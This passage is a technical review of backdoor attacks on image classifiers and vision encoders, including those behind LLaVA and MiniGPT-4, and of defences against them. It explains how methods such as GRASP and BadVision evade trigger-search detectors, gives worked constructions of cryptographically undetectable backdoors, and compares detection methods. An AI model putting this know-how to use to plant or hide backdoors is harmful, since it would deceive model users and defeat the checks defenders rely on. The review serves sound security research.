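A copy with 75% of its signs correct is as far from the trigger as an image with no trigger, so no radius can guarantee that the copy works.

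A copy whose error exceeds the radius can still activate the backdoor, because the radius describes only the most damaging kind of change. For example, if a backdoor activates when at least half of the pattern's strength is present, fading the trigger to just under half strength disables it, which gives a radius of about 0.28. The copy with 90% correct signs keeps 80% of the pattern's strength, because the 10% with wrong signs cancels another 10%. It therefore still works, although its error of 0.35 is larger than the radius. If the backdoor needed 90% of the strength, the radius would be about 0.06 and the same copy would fail.

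### Why gradient descent may miss a narrow trigger

Trigger inversion usually starts from a random pattern and changes it step by step in whichever direction lowers the loss. If the trigger has a wide radius, the loss is already low some distance from the trigger, so the search can reach the low-loss region from many starting points. If the radius is narrow, the loss stays high until the pattern is nearly right and then drops steeply. The search then has to start near the trigger by luck, and a long step can skip past the low-loss region.

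Zhu and colleagues support this with a model of a search along a single line, on which the loss is made up of straight segments. The trigger lies in a basin, and the model assumes that steps inside the basin are too short to leave it. Let q be the share of starting points outside the basin and p the chance that a step from outside lands inside. The chance that the search has reached the basin after n steps is then

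1 − q(1 − p)ⁿ

The published theorem has (4 − p)ⁿ(1 − p) in place of (1 − p)ⁿ, which can't be right because it gives negative probabilities. The formula above follows from the proof's assumptions.

If the basin covers 10% of the line and each step has a 5% chance of landing in it, the search has a 68% chance of success after 20 steps. If both figures are ten times smaller, the chance of success falls to 10%. But in this model the search can get stuck only in the trigger's own basin, so it always succeeds given enough steps. A real search through thousands of pixel values can get stuck on some other pattern. The paper also assumes, without deriving it, that a wider trigger radius means a wider basin.

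For searches in many dimensions, the paper uses a standard result about gradient descent. After k steps, the remaining error is at most (1 − μ/L)ᵏ times the initial error, where L limits how quickly the slope can change and μ is a constant that depends on the function. With μ = 1, this bound after 20 steps is 12% of the initial error if L = 10 and 82% if L = 100. But the result applies only to functions on which gradient descent can't get stuck at a bad solution, and getting stuck is one of the main risks in trigger inversion.

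### How Gradient Shaping narrows the radius

Zhu and colleagues call their method GRASP, short for gradient shaping. It works through the training data, so the attacker doesn't need to control the training. The usual poisoned images carry the trigger and the target label. GRASP adds some images whose trigger has random noise on it and which keep their correct labels. (The abstract describes the method as lowering the rate at which the model's output changes near the trigger, but the body of the paper explains that it raises the rate.)

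If the trained model gives the exactly triggered image and its noisy copy their assigned labels, its answer has to change somewhere between them, so the radius for that image can't be larger than the distance between the two. A related theorem in the paper concerns steepness. It assumes that the model fits the clean, triggered and noisy images, and that the noise is smaller on average than the change made by the trigger. The proof compares how steep the model has to be with and without the noisy copies. A real network could be steeper than required in either case, so the theorem doesn't show what training will produce.

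### Ten attacks and four searches

Zhu and colleagues first measured the radius for ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10, including LIRA and WaNet. For each attack, they trained ten backdoored and ten clean models and tested how well Neural Cleanse could tell them apart. Attacks with a smaller radius were generally harder to detect, and radius accounted for 60% of the variation in detection (r² = 0.60).

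That relationship is fairly strong, but it is based on only ten attacks, which differ in much more than radius. A faint trigger necessarily has a small radius, and Neural Cleanse may miss it for other reasons, such as its preference for small masks.

Applying GRASP to an existing attack is a better test because the trigger stays the same. The table shows AUROC (0.5 is chance) on CIFAR-10 before and after GRASP, for one type of network. TABOR is a search method similar to Neural Cleanse.

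| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | K-ARM | Pixel Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible patch) | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.84 → 0.56 | 0.85 → 0.60 | 0.92 → 0.80 |
| DEFEAT (faint universal perturbation) | 0.65 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.78 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.61 |
| Average of seven attacks | 0.71 → 0.55 | 0.70 → 0.57 | 0.76 → 0.63 | 0.82 → 0.70 |

All four detection methods got worse, and Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing. DEFEAT gained much less from GRASP than BadNets did. DEFEAT was already hard to detect, and a faint trigger starts with a smaller radius, so there is less to reduce. K-ARM still had some success against DEFEAT.

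The exact scores may be unreliable, because the paper describes only two backdoored and two clean models for each combination of dataset and network. With so few models, AUROC can only take values such as 0.5 or 0.75, and the paper doesn't explain how it arrived at finer ones. The direction is consistent, though, across three datasets and four types of network.

GRASP also made the reconstructed triggers less useful for repair. After a BadNets model was retrained with Neural Cleanse's pattern, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 11%. With GRASP, it was still 87%. The search had apparently missed the planted trigger in the GRASP models and found a weakness that clean models have too. The patterns recovered after GRASP worked on 89% of images in a clean model, compared with less than 0.1% for those from ordinary BadNets models.

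Pixel Backdoor performed better. The patterns it found in the GRASP models worked on only 12% of images in a clean model, and retraining with them lowered the real trigger's success rate by 59 percentage points. The planted trigger was evidently within reach of at least one gradient-based search.

If a search misses the trigger mainly by overshooting it, shorter steps should help. The researchers tried Neural Cleanse with steps as small as a tenth of the usual minimum, and AUROC stayed at about 0.55. Either overshooting isn't the main problem or the shorter steps didn't take the search far enough from its starting point.

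Later work on a faint whole-image trigger was less encouraging for attackers. Jindal and colleagues tried to make BadCLIP reject noisy copies of its trigger, but this weakened the real trigger more than the ones CLIP-Inspector reconstructed.

### How BadVision trains an encoder to ignore decoys

BadVision, the 2025 attack by Liu and Zhang on the encoders of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, makes its trigger hard to find in another way. The trigger is a universal perturbation of at most 8/255, chosen because it already partly works on the clean encoder.

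The attacker also trains the encoder to treat other perturbations as a clean encoder would. During training, the attacker repeatedly searches, as DECREE does, for a perturbation that pulls the feature vectors of different images together, but excludes patterns that resemble the real trigger. The encoder then learns to give images with this perturbation the same vectors that the clean encoder gives them.

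Feng and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade DECREE by spreading out the vectors of triggered images, but the attack then succeeded less often. Liu and Zhang wanted chatbots to describe a particular target image in detail, so spreading the vectors would have defeated their purpose. They designed BadVision to keep the vectors close together and tried to ensure that only the real trigger would move an image's vector into that cluster.

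BadVision succeeded on nearly every image, far more often than an unplanted universal perturbation with the same bound. The feature vectors show how much the planting adds. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the average similarity to the target's vector was:

| Encoder | No trigger | Unplanted perturbation | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| EVA | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

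The backdoor also survived fine-tuning. After the researchers retrained the CLIP encoder on 30,000 clean photographs, the trigger still worked on 94% of images.

### DECREE's results on BadVision

For BadVision, DECREE's normalised mask size was 0.220 with CLIP and 0.498 with EVA. Both are above the threshold of 0.1, so DECREE flagged neither encoder. It did flag both encoders when Liu and Zhang used BadEncoder's white square instead. They also varied the decoys in CLIP to see which part of the training mattered:

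| CLIP encoder | Normalised mask size |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.223 |
| Chosen trigger, no decoys | 0.051 |
| Chosen trigger, random perturbations as decoys | 0.093 |
| Chosen trigger, decoys found by search (BadVision) | 0.220 |

Without decoys, the backdoor was easy to detect. Random perturbations used as decoys helped the attacker a little but left the encoder below the threshold, while decoys found by search made it look almost exactly like a clean one. An attacker who wants the model to ignore the patterns a gradient search finds has to search for them too, which may help explain why random noise did so little against CLIP-Inspector.

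A stamped copy of the trigger would fall below DECREE's threshold of 0.1. To imitate the trigger's change of 8/255, or about 0.031, on mid-grey pixels, the stamped pattern would need a mask of about 0.063 everywhere. If DECREE's search had found such a copy and the copy had worked, DECREE would have flagged the encoder.

But such a copy would be inaccurate, because stamping changes dark and bright pixels by different amounts. If an image's pixel values were spread evenly from black to white, the copy's ℓ2 error would be about 58% of the trigger's size, only slightly better than the 63% for the copy with 90% correct signs. DECREE may have produced a close copy that didn't work, or it may never have come close to the trigger. Liu and Zhang didn't measure the trigger's radius, so their results don't show which happened. The decoy training also doesn't directly teach the encoder to reject near-copies,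 because the decoys are meant to be unlike the trigger.

Liu and Zhang report running only one trigger search, DECREE. A search better suited to BadVision would add a bounded perturbation to every pixel, as CLIP-Inspector does, but look for a perturbation that pulls the feature vectors together instead of checking a list of classes. The attacker's search for decoys resembles this one, so BadVision might resist it. But a defender's search could still find the real trigger, because it wouldn't steer away from that trigger as the attacker's does.

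Liu and Zhang also made an untargeted version, which pushes triggered images away from their usual vectors and from each other. The triggered images then form no cluster for DECREE to find, and the normalised mask size was 0.157. The trigger cut LLaVA's score for captioning COCO photographs from 95.6 to 2.4. It no longer produces a chosen answer, so this version suits an attacker who only wants the chatbot to fail.

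### Can a faint trigger survive compression?

An attacker's own file may be altered before it reaches the model. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the changes images undergo as they spread online may destroy BadVision's trigger, and that making an imperceptible trigger robust to those changes remains unsolved.

Compression can change an image more than a faint trigger does. If a compressed 32×32 image has a PSNR of 35 dB, its ℓ2 distance from the original is about 0.99, nearly twice the norm of a trigger that changes every value by 0.01. Since that trigger's radius is at most 0.55, training cannot guarantee that it survives every distortion of this size. Whether it survives compression depends on how much of the pattern the compression removes.

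JPEG mostly discards fine detail, which is where many invisible triggers are. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested a trigger that alternates from pixel to pixel. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 kept the trigger's success rate below 1%. A coarser pattern survived milder compression, so an attacker can avoid some of the loss with a coarser trigger. In 2022, *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* found that strong JPEG compression weakened its subtle perturbations more than it weakened a trigger confined to a small area, but that the perturbations still worked well after rotation and cropping.

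Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, measured the effect on three invisible triggers. On CIFAR-10, the success rates after compression were:

| Trigger | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan (changes high frequencies) | 13% | 11% |
| BppAttack (reduces colour shades) | 44% | 13% |
| WaNet (bends the image) | 78% | 17% |

All three had high success rates without compression. But the researchers also compressed the poisoned training images, so the models may never have learned the triggers properly. The results are only indirect evidence about an encoder that already has a working backdoor. BppAttack and WaNet also gave very different results on the two networks, so whether a trigger survives compression depends on more than its pattern.

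An attacker who compresses the images can protect the trigger by using more data for the parts that contain it. This raised FTrojan's success rate with ResNet-18 to 95%. But the protection didn't last when someone else saved the file again. On traffic signs, JPEG compression at its default quality reduced the protected trigger's success rate to 18%.

Attackers who control the training can also do the opposite of GRASP and teach the model to accept altered copies of the trigger. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested three triggers that worked on 7%, 55% and 86% of images after JPEG compression. When the attacker trained the model to withstand compression, all three worked on about 99%. An attacker might combine the two approaches by training the model to accept the distortions that compression causes and reject others, but a defender's search could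 find any kind of altered copy that the model accepts.

GRASP itself didn't make a visible patch more fragile. Zhu and colleagues compared BadNets with and without it under five levels of JPEG compression. From the mildest level to the strongest, the success rate fell from 71% to 39% without GRASP and from 69% to 43% with it. When they lowered the contrast, the GRASP trigger did better at every level. A smaller radius means that some small change can disable the trigger, but compression may not produce that change. The test used a patch, though, which is much stronger than a faint trigger and so can lose more of its radius and still work.

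Zhu and colleagues also identify a lower limit on how small the trigger's radius can usefully be. Clean images have a radius too, the smallest change that alters the model's normal answer. If the trigger's radius is smaller than that, a defender can add enough noise to disable the trigger without changing the model's answers on clean images. They found it easy to shrink the radius for BadNets while staying above this limit. An attacker with a faint trigger starts with a smaller radius and so has less room to shrink it.

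BadVision's trigger was fairly robust when *BackdoorIDS* tested two methods that try to clean an image before the model sees it. ZIP, which transforms the image and rebuilds it with a generative model, lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 82%. SampDetox, which adds noise and then removes it, lowered the rate to 44%. Both also made captions of clean photographs worse, lowering scores from 85 to 72 with ZIP and 68 with SampDetox. The paper tested ordinary JPEG compression and noise only on patch triggers.

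The same paper reports that when an image carries a whole-image trigger, covering a small part of the image hardly changes its feature vector, and that the trigger fails only when almost half of it is affected. Covering five of the image's 256 blocks can easily change the image more, in ℓ2 norm, than removing BadVision's trigger altogether. The encoder therefore tolerates some large errors in the trigger, even though DECREE couldn't find the trigger.

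## Are there triggers that no efficient search can find?

Yes, a model can be deliberately built to have such triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently find an input that activates it, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. "Efficiently" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible image. The proof doesn't cover encoders that attackers have retrained to respond to a universal trigger.

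### A secret check on odd and even sums

The simplest version of the construction uses a checksum. The attacker adds a small network that runs alongside the classifier and checks each image. The model outputs the classifier's answer unless the image passes the check, in which case it outputs the attacker's.

To set up the check, the attacker divides the values in an image into n groups and secretly decides for each group whether its sum must be odd or even. An image passes only if every group obeys its rule. (The published version uses the signs of the inputs, but odd and even pixel values work the same way.) Here is an example with nine values in three groups:

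| Values | Sum | Secret rule | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 33, 76 | 229 (odd) | odd | none |
| 200, 201, 14 | 415 (odd) | even | 14 becomes 15 |
| 90, 55, 18 | 163 (odd) | even | 18 becomes 19 |

Changing two values by one step each, on a scale of 255, makes the image pass. An unaltered image has a 1 in 8 chance of passing by accident with three groups, and a 1 in 2ⁿ chance with n groups. Goldwasser and colleagues have in mind an n of about 2,048. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so each group would hold about 73. About half the groups would already satisfy their rule, so the attacker would change about 1,024 values, less than 1% of the total, by the smallest step an image file can record. One more value determines which answer the network gives.

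This check gives a gradient search no useful gradient, because its output stays at zero until every group is right. But the network's weights contain the secret rules, so anyone who understands the weights can read the rules. Triggered images also reveal the rules, because their groups all have the same pattern of odd and even sums.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature shows that a message came from a particular sender and that nobody has altered it. The sender has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. The sender uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits that is valid only for that message. Anyone can check the signature with the verification key, but making one for a new message without the signing key would take an infeasible amount of computing. This remains true even for someone who has already seen signatures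 on many messages of their own choosing.

In the signature version of the backdoor, the network treats an image as three pieces of data: the main content w, the attacker's chosen answer y, and a signature σ. The last two can be stored in the lowest bits of a few thousand pixel values, where a viewer won't notice them. The backdoored classifier then follows one rule:

- if σ is a valid signature of w and y together, return the answer y
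- otherwise, return whatever the original classifier would have returned

To trigger the backdoor on a new picture, the attacker signs the picture's content together with the chosen answer and writes the signature into those low bits. The network contains only the verification key, which can check signatures but not make them.

### What the proof guarantees

The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it. Under this assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues prove two properties of a backdoor added to a model trained by any procedure.

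The backdoor is black-box undetectable. A tester who can submit any images and read the answers, but cannot look inside the model, can do barely better than guessing at whether it is the backdoored model or the original.

It is also non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered images doesn't help an outsider make new ones. Because an outsider may be able to find ordinary adversarial examples without that help, the definition compares an outsider who has only the model with one who can also request triggered versions of any images. It requires that the second succeed at most negligibly more often than the first.

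The proof covers any new image that an outsider produces after seeing some triggered ones. If the image contains a valid signature, the outsider has forged it, which the signature scheme makes infeasible. If it doesn't, the outsider didn't need the triggered images, because they could have learned just as much by putting their own verification key into a copy of the model and signing some practice images with the matching signing key.

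Suppose a defender catches a triggered photograph of a cat and also has the original. Subtracting one from the other would reveal a universal trigger, but here it shows only which low bits the attacker changed. If the defender copies the triggered image's low bits into a photograph of a dog, the check fails because those bits contain a signature for the cat. The triggered cat photograph will still activate the backdoor, but it doesn't help the defender make another.

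Trigger inversion normally uses the model's weights, so black-box undetectability alone wouldn't rule it out. But the paper also shows that even someone with a full description of the backdoored model cannot efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original, because finding one would require forging a signature. The perturbation depends on both the image and the signing key, so there is no universal trigger to recover, and an efficient search can't find a surrogate trigger either. The search may still return a pattern that fools the model, but only by exploiting a weakness the original classifier also has.

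The basic version is fragile because changing one bit of the signed content invalidates the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so damaged data can be restored, would let the backdoor survive disturbances much smaller than the trigger.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. Ordinary images never pass the check, so in most natural designs they produce no gradient that would change the check's weights. The paper also shows how to make any network immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. But the proof is for networks of on/off units, and a developer would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

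### Can a defender see the backdoor in the weights?

Goldwasser and colleagues say they made no effort to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes the check as easy to discover that way. A defender who found it could remove it without learning a trigger, even when finding a trigger is infeasible.

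A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one even when given all the weights. The 2022 paper proves this for two kinds of small network whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. One kind uses random Fourier features. For each random vector g, the first layer computes

cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g·x is a weighted sum of the inputs and b is a random shift. Training sets only the final layer, which adds up these features with different weights. The sign of the total is the answer.

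The attacker follows the agreed procedure on the customer's data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. The attacker chooses each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half, where k is a secret pattern. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which flips the sign of every feature and of the answer. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the feature is 0.81. If g·k is 3.5, adding k raises the total to 3.6 and the feature becomes −0.81.

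The guarantee assumes that certain problems of finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points) are hard even for quantum computers. For the other kind of network, which uses a different activation function, the guarantee assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting a hidden direction with few non-zero entries in noisy data.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one has a universal trigger, k. An efficient search of the weights can't recover k, because knowing it would reveal that the attacker had chosen the vectors g. But the backdoor is replicable, since anyone with one triggered input and its original can calculate k. The trigger changes only a small share of an input's values, typically by about 2 each. That is more than the full range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1, so k isn't a faint whole-image trigger.

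Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone who doesn't know k can efficiently find adversarial examples for this model that are stronger than the attacker's. A search of a white-box undetectable model may therefore find a perturbation that works, but the proof rules out using the result to tell the model from a clean one.

### Extending the guarantee to larger networks

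Obfuscation makes a program very hard to understand without changing what it does. The most promising practical way to hide a signature check is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues thought this guarantee was too weak to hide the check. A backdoored model and its original give different outputs on signed images, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

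Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, avoided the problem by changing what counts as a clean model. They assume that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release, to protect trade secrets and training data. They prove that, under this assumption and if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whatever the training method. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. Developers publish encoders such as CLIP as ordinary weights, so an obfuscated encoder would attract attention.

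*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes an attack on ordinary pretrained classifiers. The trigger is a universal perturbation of up to 24/255 that moves the feature vector in a secret direction. The attacker alters some weights in the final layers to carry that signal to the target class, then adds random noise to hide the change. Distinguishing the backdoored model from a clean model with only the noise added is provably at least as hard as sparse PCA. In tests of Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, the average difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate was 0.12, where 1 is perfect detection and 0 is no better than guessing.

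The guarantee applies in the limit of very wide layers, and the paper's results show it can fail at realistic sizes. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.8% with the noise alone but averaged 78.3% with the backdoor. A defender could identify many of these backdoored models just by measuring accuracy. With a Vision Transformer, the gap was only 0.2 points, so that test would not work.

Eggen and colleagues object that normal training does not produce weights with added noise, so using such weights as the standard of comparison is artificial. Their own attack strengthens a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture, without proof, that a defender who cannot train a clean model for comparison cannot detect the change in practice. Triggers worked on 85% to 100% of images from the chosen class. The same triggers had success rates of 0% to 96% on clean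 models, so in some cases the backdoor added very little.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest kind of undetectability, which holds even against unlimited computing power, for deep networks with a fixed random first layer. But their backdoor lets the attacker make a large change to an input while barely changing the output, the reverse of what a faint trigger does.

### When is defence possible in principle?

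No detector can work against every attack without some assumption about the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove this in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, but stress that detection can still work in specific settings.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, studied a setting in which the defender judges one input at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe it as a game:

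1. The attacker chooses a normal function and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

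The random choice in step 2 is essential, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could make the backdoor undetectable.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a class of functions by the largest number of inputs to which they can assign every possible combination of labels. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the chance of failure is about 0.1%, up to a constant factor.

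The defender trains substitute functions on small samples labelled by the suspect function, then has them vote on the input being checked. If most of them disagree with the suspect function, the defender rejects the input. A backdoor that affects fewer ordinary inputs is easier to defend against, since the samples are less likely to include any of its wrong answers.

Whether a defender with limited computing time can succeed depends on the type of function. The defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only needs to check whether an input leads to an unusually deep branch. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The proof uses deliberately obfuscated circuits, so it doesn't show that an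 ordinary trained encoder is impossible to defend. The game also treats a single input as the trigger, not a pattern that the attacker can add to any image.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method replaces an input the attacker may have prepared for with random inputs, then combines the model's outputs.

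Suppose a model should double every number, but a backdoor makes it return 99 for 7 and only for 7. To find the correct answer for 7, the defender splits it at random into, say, 2.4 and 4.6. The model returns 4.8 and 9.2, which add up to 14. The attacker can't predict which numbers the defender will use, and repeating the process with other splits guards against an occasional wrong answer.

The method needs only the model's answers, not its weights, and it assumes nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor. The model must be accurate on most ordinary inputs, and the correct labels must be close to a certain kind of function of the inputs. If that function is linear or polynomial, the defender can correct the model's answers one input at a time. If it is "Fourier-heavy", a class that includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce a complete clean model. In both cases, the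 result is guaranteed to be nearly the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

Averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input gives no such guarantee, because the attacker can also corrupt the answers for all the nearby inputs. The random questions avoid this problem because they are spread over the whole range of ordinary inputs. But image recognition has no known structure that would allow the same method. For example, nobody knows how to split a photograph of a cat into two random photographs whose labels add up to "cat".

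## What can a defender do without recovering the trigger?

A defender can alter or screen the images that reach the model, check whether the model's features match the image, or look for suspicious weights. All three have stopped some faint triggers, but most tests used patch triggers, the screening methods reject many clean images, and an attacker who expects a check on the weights can evade it.

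### Altering every image

The easiest defence is to process each image before it reaches the model, but whether this works depends on the trigger's pattern. Suppose a service halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels. If the trigger alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 from one pixel to the next, the four changes in each block add up to zero and the trigger disappears. If the changes within each block all have the same sign, the trigger survives at full strength.

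Coarse patterns also survive JPEG compression better than fine ones. *Checkerboard* found the same for a filter that breaks an image into waves and removes the finest ones. The filter suppressed a trigger that changed from pixel to pixel, but a coarser version of the trigger was much more robust. Neither compression nor filtering removes the backdoor from the model.

Random noise is less effective against a whole-image trigger than its strength suggests. Imagine a part of the network that multiplies each pixel value by the trigger's sign at that position and adds up the results. A trigger of size ε on n values contributes nε to the sum, while independent noise with standard deviation σ typically contributes about σ√n. The ratio of trigger to noise is

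ε√n / σ

For a detector that matches the trigger pattern perfectly, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 11 on a 32×32 colour image with a trigger of 0.01 and noise of 0.05. The trigger stands out clearly even though the noise is five times as strong at each pixel. On a 336×336 image, the ratio is 116. Real networks don't match patterns perfectly, but the calculation helps explain how INACTIVE could keep working almost every time under Poisson noise.

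Methods that also rebuild the image do more damage to the trigger. In *BackdoorIDS*'s tests, ZIP cut the success rate of BadEncoder's white square from 99% to 16%, and SampDetox cut it to 11%. Both were much less effective against BadVision's faint trigger. Faintness may not be the only reason, because an optimised patch in CLIP still succeeded 55% of the time after ZIP and 47% after SampDetox. Both methods also lowered the BadEncoder model's clean accuracy from 79% to about 63%.

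### Redrawing the picture from its features

A defender can instead leave the image unchanged and decide whether to trust it. If a backdoor makes an encoder give a photograph of a dog the feature vector of a banana, the vector no longer matches the photograph. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) detects this mismatch by turning the vector back into a picture.

They start with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator that normally works from a text prompt, and fine-tune it to work from the suspect encoder's feature vectors. A reference encoder, DINOv2, then compares the original image x with the generated one:

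score = s(r(x), r(G(f(x))))

Here f is the suspect encoder, G is the generator, r is the reference encoder and s is cosine similarity. The vector contains too little detail for G to copy the input exactly, but the picture generated from a clean photograph of a dog should still show a dog. A low similarity score suggests that the input contains a trigger.

The method doesn't depend directly on the trigger's size or position. Latent matching gives the attacker limited protection, because it makes triggered vectors resemble clean ones as a group, but each triggered vector still describes the wrong picture. DEFUSE caught 80% of triggered images from DRUPE, an encoder attack that uses such matching, and 85% of the images it flagged were triggered.

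The defender needs clean images to train the generator, but doesn't need triggered images or any information about the attack. In the main tests, the clean images came from 900 ImageNet classes that the attacks on purely visual encoders had not used. Adding up to 30,000 triggered images, about 3% of the total, made little difference.

Most of the seven attacks in the study used a 50×50-pixel patch. The clearest test on a faint trigger was the CTRL attack, where DEFUSE caught 76% of triggered images, and 77% of the images it flagged were triggered. Triggered images apparently made up half of the test, since about half of the images flagged by detectors that did no better than guessing were triggered. If so, DEFUSE wrongly flagged about 23% of clean images. Rejecting every flagged image would reduce CTRL's success rate from 64% to at most 25%. Clean accuracy would fall from 52% to roughly 40%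 if rejected images count as errors and the false alarms are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

Real services would presumably receive far fewer triggered images. If 1% of uploads had the trigger and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 30 would be correct.

Chen and colleagues also tested four patch attacks with 1% of the images poisoned, letting the defender discard at most 10% of the data. DEFUSE found 93% of the poisoned images for one attack on CLIP and reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to zero. For BadEncoder it found only 39%, and the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised detection to almost 100% for all four attacks. This test did not include CTRL.

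The generator can also clean an image by adding some noise and redrawing it. This cut the success rates of two patch attacks on CLIP, from 95% to 8% and from 89% to zero. But the encoder then classified only 22% and 28% of the triggered images correctly.

An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add another perturbation, of up to 16/255, to make the generated picture match the original. In a test on 50 images, this lowered AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise before the check raised it to 0.90.

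### Comparing several encoders

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares feature vectors without generating a picture. It builds on the hypothesis that large encoders trained separately come to represent images in similar ways. If two trusted encoders produce vectors typical of a dog for an image, and the suspect encoder produces one typical of a banana, the suspect vector is inconsistent with the other two.

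Each encoder arranges its latent space differently, so a defender can't compare vectors from different encoders by subtracting them. Instead, the defender trains a small network to give a low score to vectors from the same image and a high score to vectors from different images. Clean images supply both kinds of example, because the defender can pair an image's suspect vector with its own reference vectors or with another image's. Training needs no labels, triggered images or access to the suspect encoder's weights.

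Another version of the network repairs the suspect vector. It learns to recover a clean vector from a noisy copy, using the reference vectors as a guide. The downstream classifier can then use the repaired vector without retraining.

The repair used SigLIP2 and DINOv2 as references and cut the average success rate of seven attacks on a purely visual encoder from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.5%. Noisy Alignment still succeeded 18% of the time, while the other six attacks, including CTRL, averaged about 1%.

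The repaired vector seems to come mainly from the reference encoders. In a separate test with four references, when all four received the clean image, the classifier's accuracy was 62.5% whether or not the suspect encoder's input had the trigger. The method therefore works more like translating trusted features into a form that the old classifier can use. This helps someone who has already built a system on the suspect encoder, but a developer starting from scratch could use a trusted encoder directly.

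The same test also covered cases where the trigger affects a reference. When only SigLIP2 received the triggered image, attack success was 26% and clean accuracy fell to 33%. When only one of the other references received it, attack success stayed at zero. When all four were affected, attack success was 100%.

Faint triggers that start out as adversarial perturbations are a particular concern because an attacker might choose one that also affects the references. Huang and colleagues have shown that one such pattern can disrupt many CLIP-type encoders. Chen and colleagues didn't test a planted trigger of this kind, but they did test ordinary adversarial perturbations. The repair reduced the share of wrong labels from nearly 100% to 36%. About 21% of clean images also got wrong labels, so the perturbations still added about 15 percentage points.

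The paper also proves that the average score separates matching vectors from mismatched ones, by an amount that depends on how much information the encoders share. But the proof assumes that a mismatched vector comes from a random, unrelated image. An attacker can choose a target similar to the image, and a photograph of a dog that the encoder represents as a wolf may be much harder to detect than a random mismatch.

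### Covering the image a little at a time

BackdoorIDS needs only the suspect encoder and the image being checked. It relies on an effect the paper calls attention hijacking. Attention maps show which parts of an image most influence a network's output, and in a triggered image nearly all of that influence comes from the trigger, whether it is a patch or a faint pattern. Covering a small part of the image therefore hardly changes the feature vector. Once the trigger stops working, the rest of the image determines the output and the vector changes abruptly.

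The detector divides the image into 256 blocks and covers them one by one in random order until three quarters are hidden. It computes a feature vector at every step and clusters the vectors, using a radius based on the average distance between the first five. If the vectors form more than one cluster, the image probably has a trigger.

For CLIP, the radius is 50 times that average distance. If the first five vectors of a triggered image differ by 0.0002 on average, the radius is 0.01, and a later jump of 0.1 splits the sequence into two clusters. If the first five vectors of a clean image differ by 0.004 on average, the radius is 0.2, and the same jump would not split the sequence.

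BadVision was the only attack tested that used a whole-image trigger. Of 2,000 photographs, 100 contained the trigger, and BackdoorIDS detected 97 of those. Rejecting the images it flagged reduced BadVision's success rate from 99% to 3%. PatchProcessing, which drops and shuffles parts of an image, detected 41 of the 100, and DeDe, which reconstructs images from their features, detected seven.

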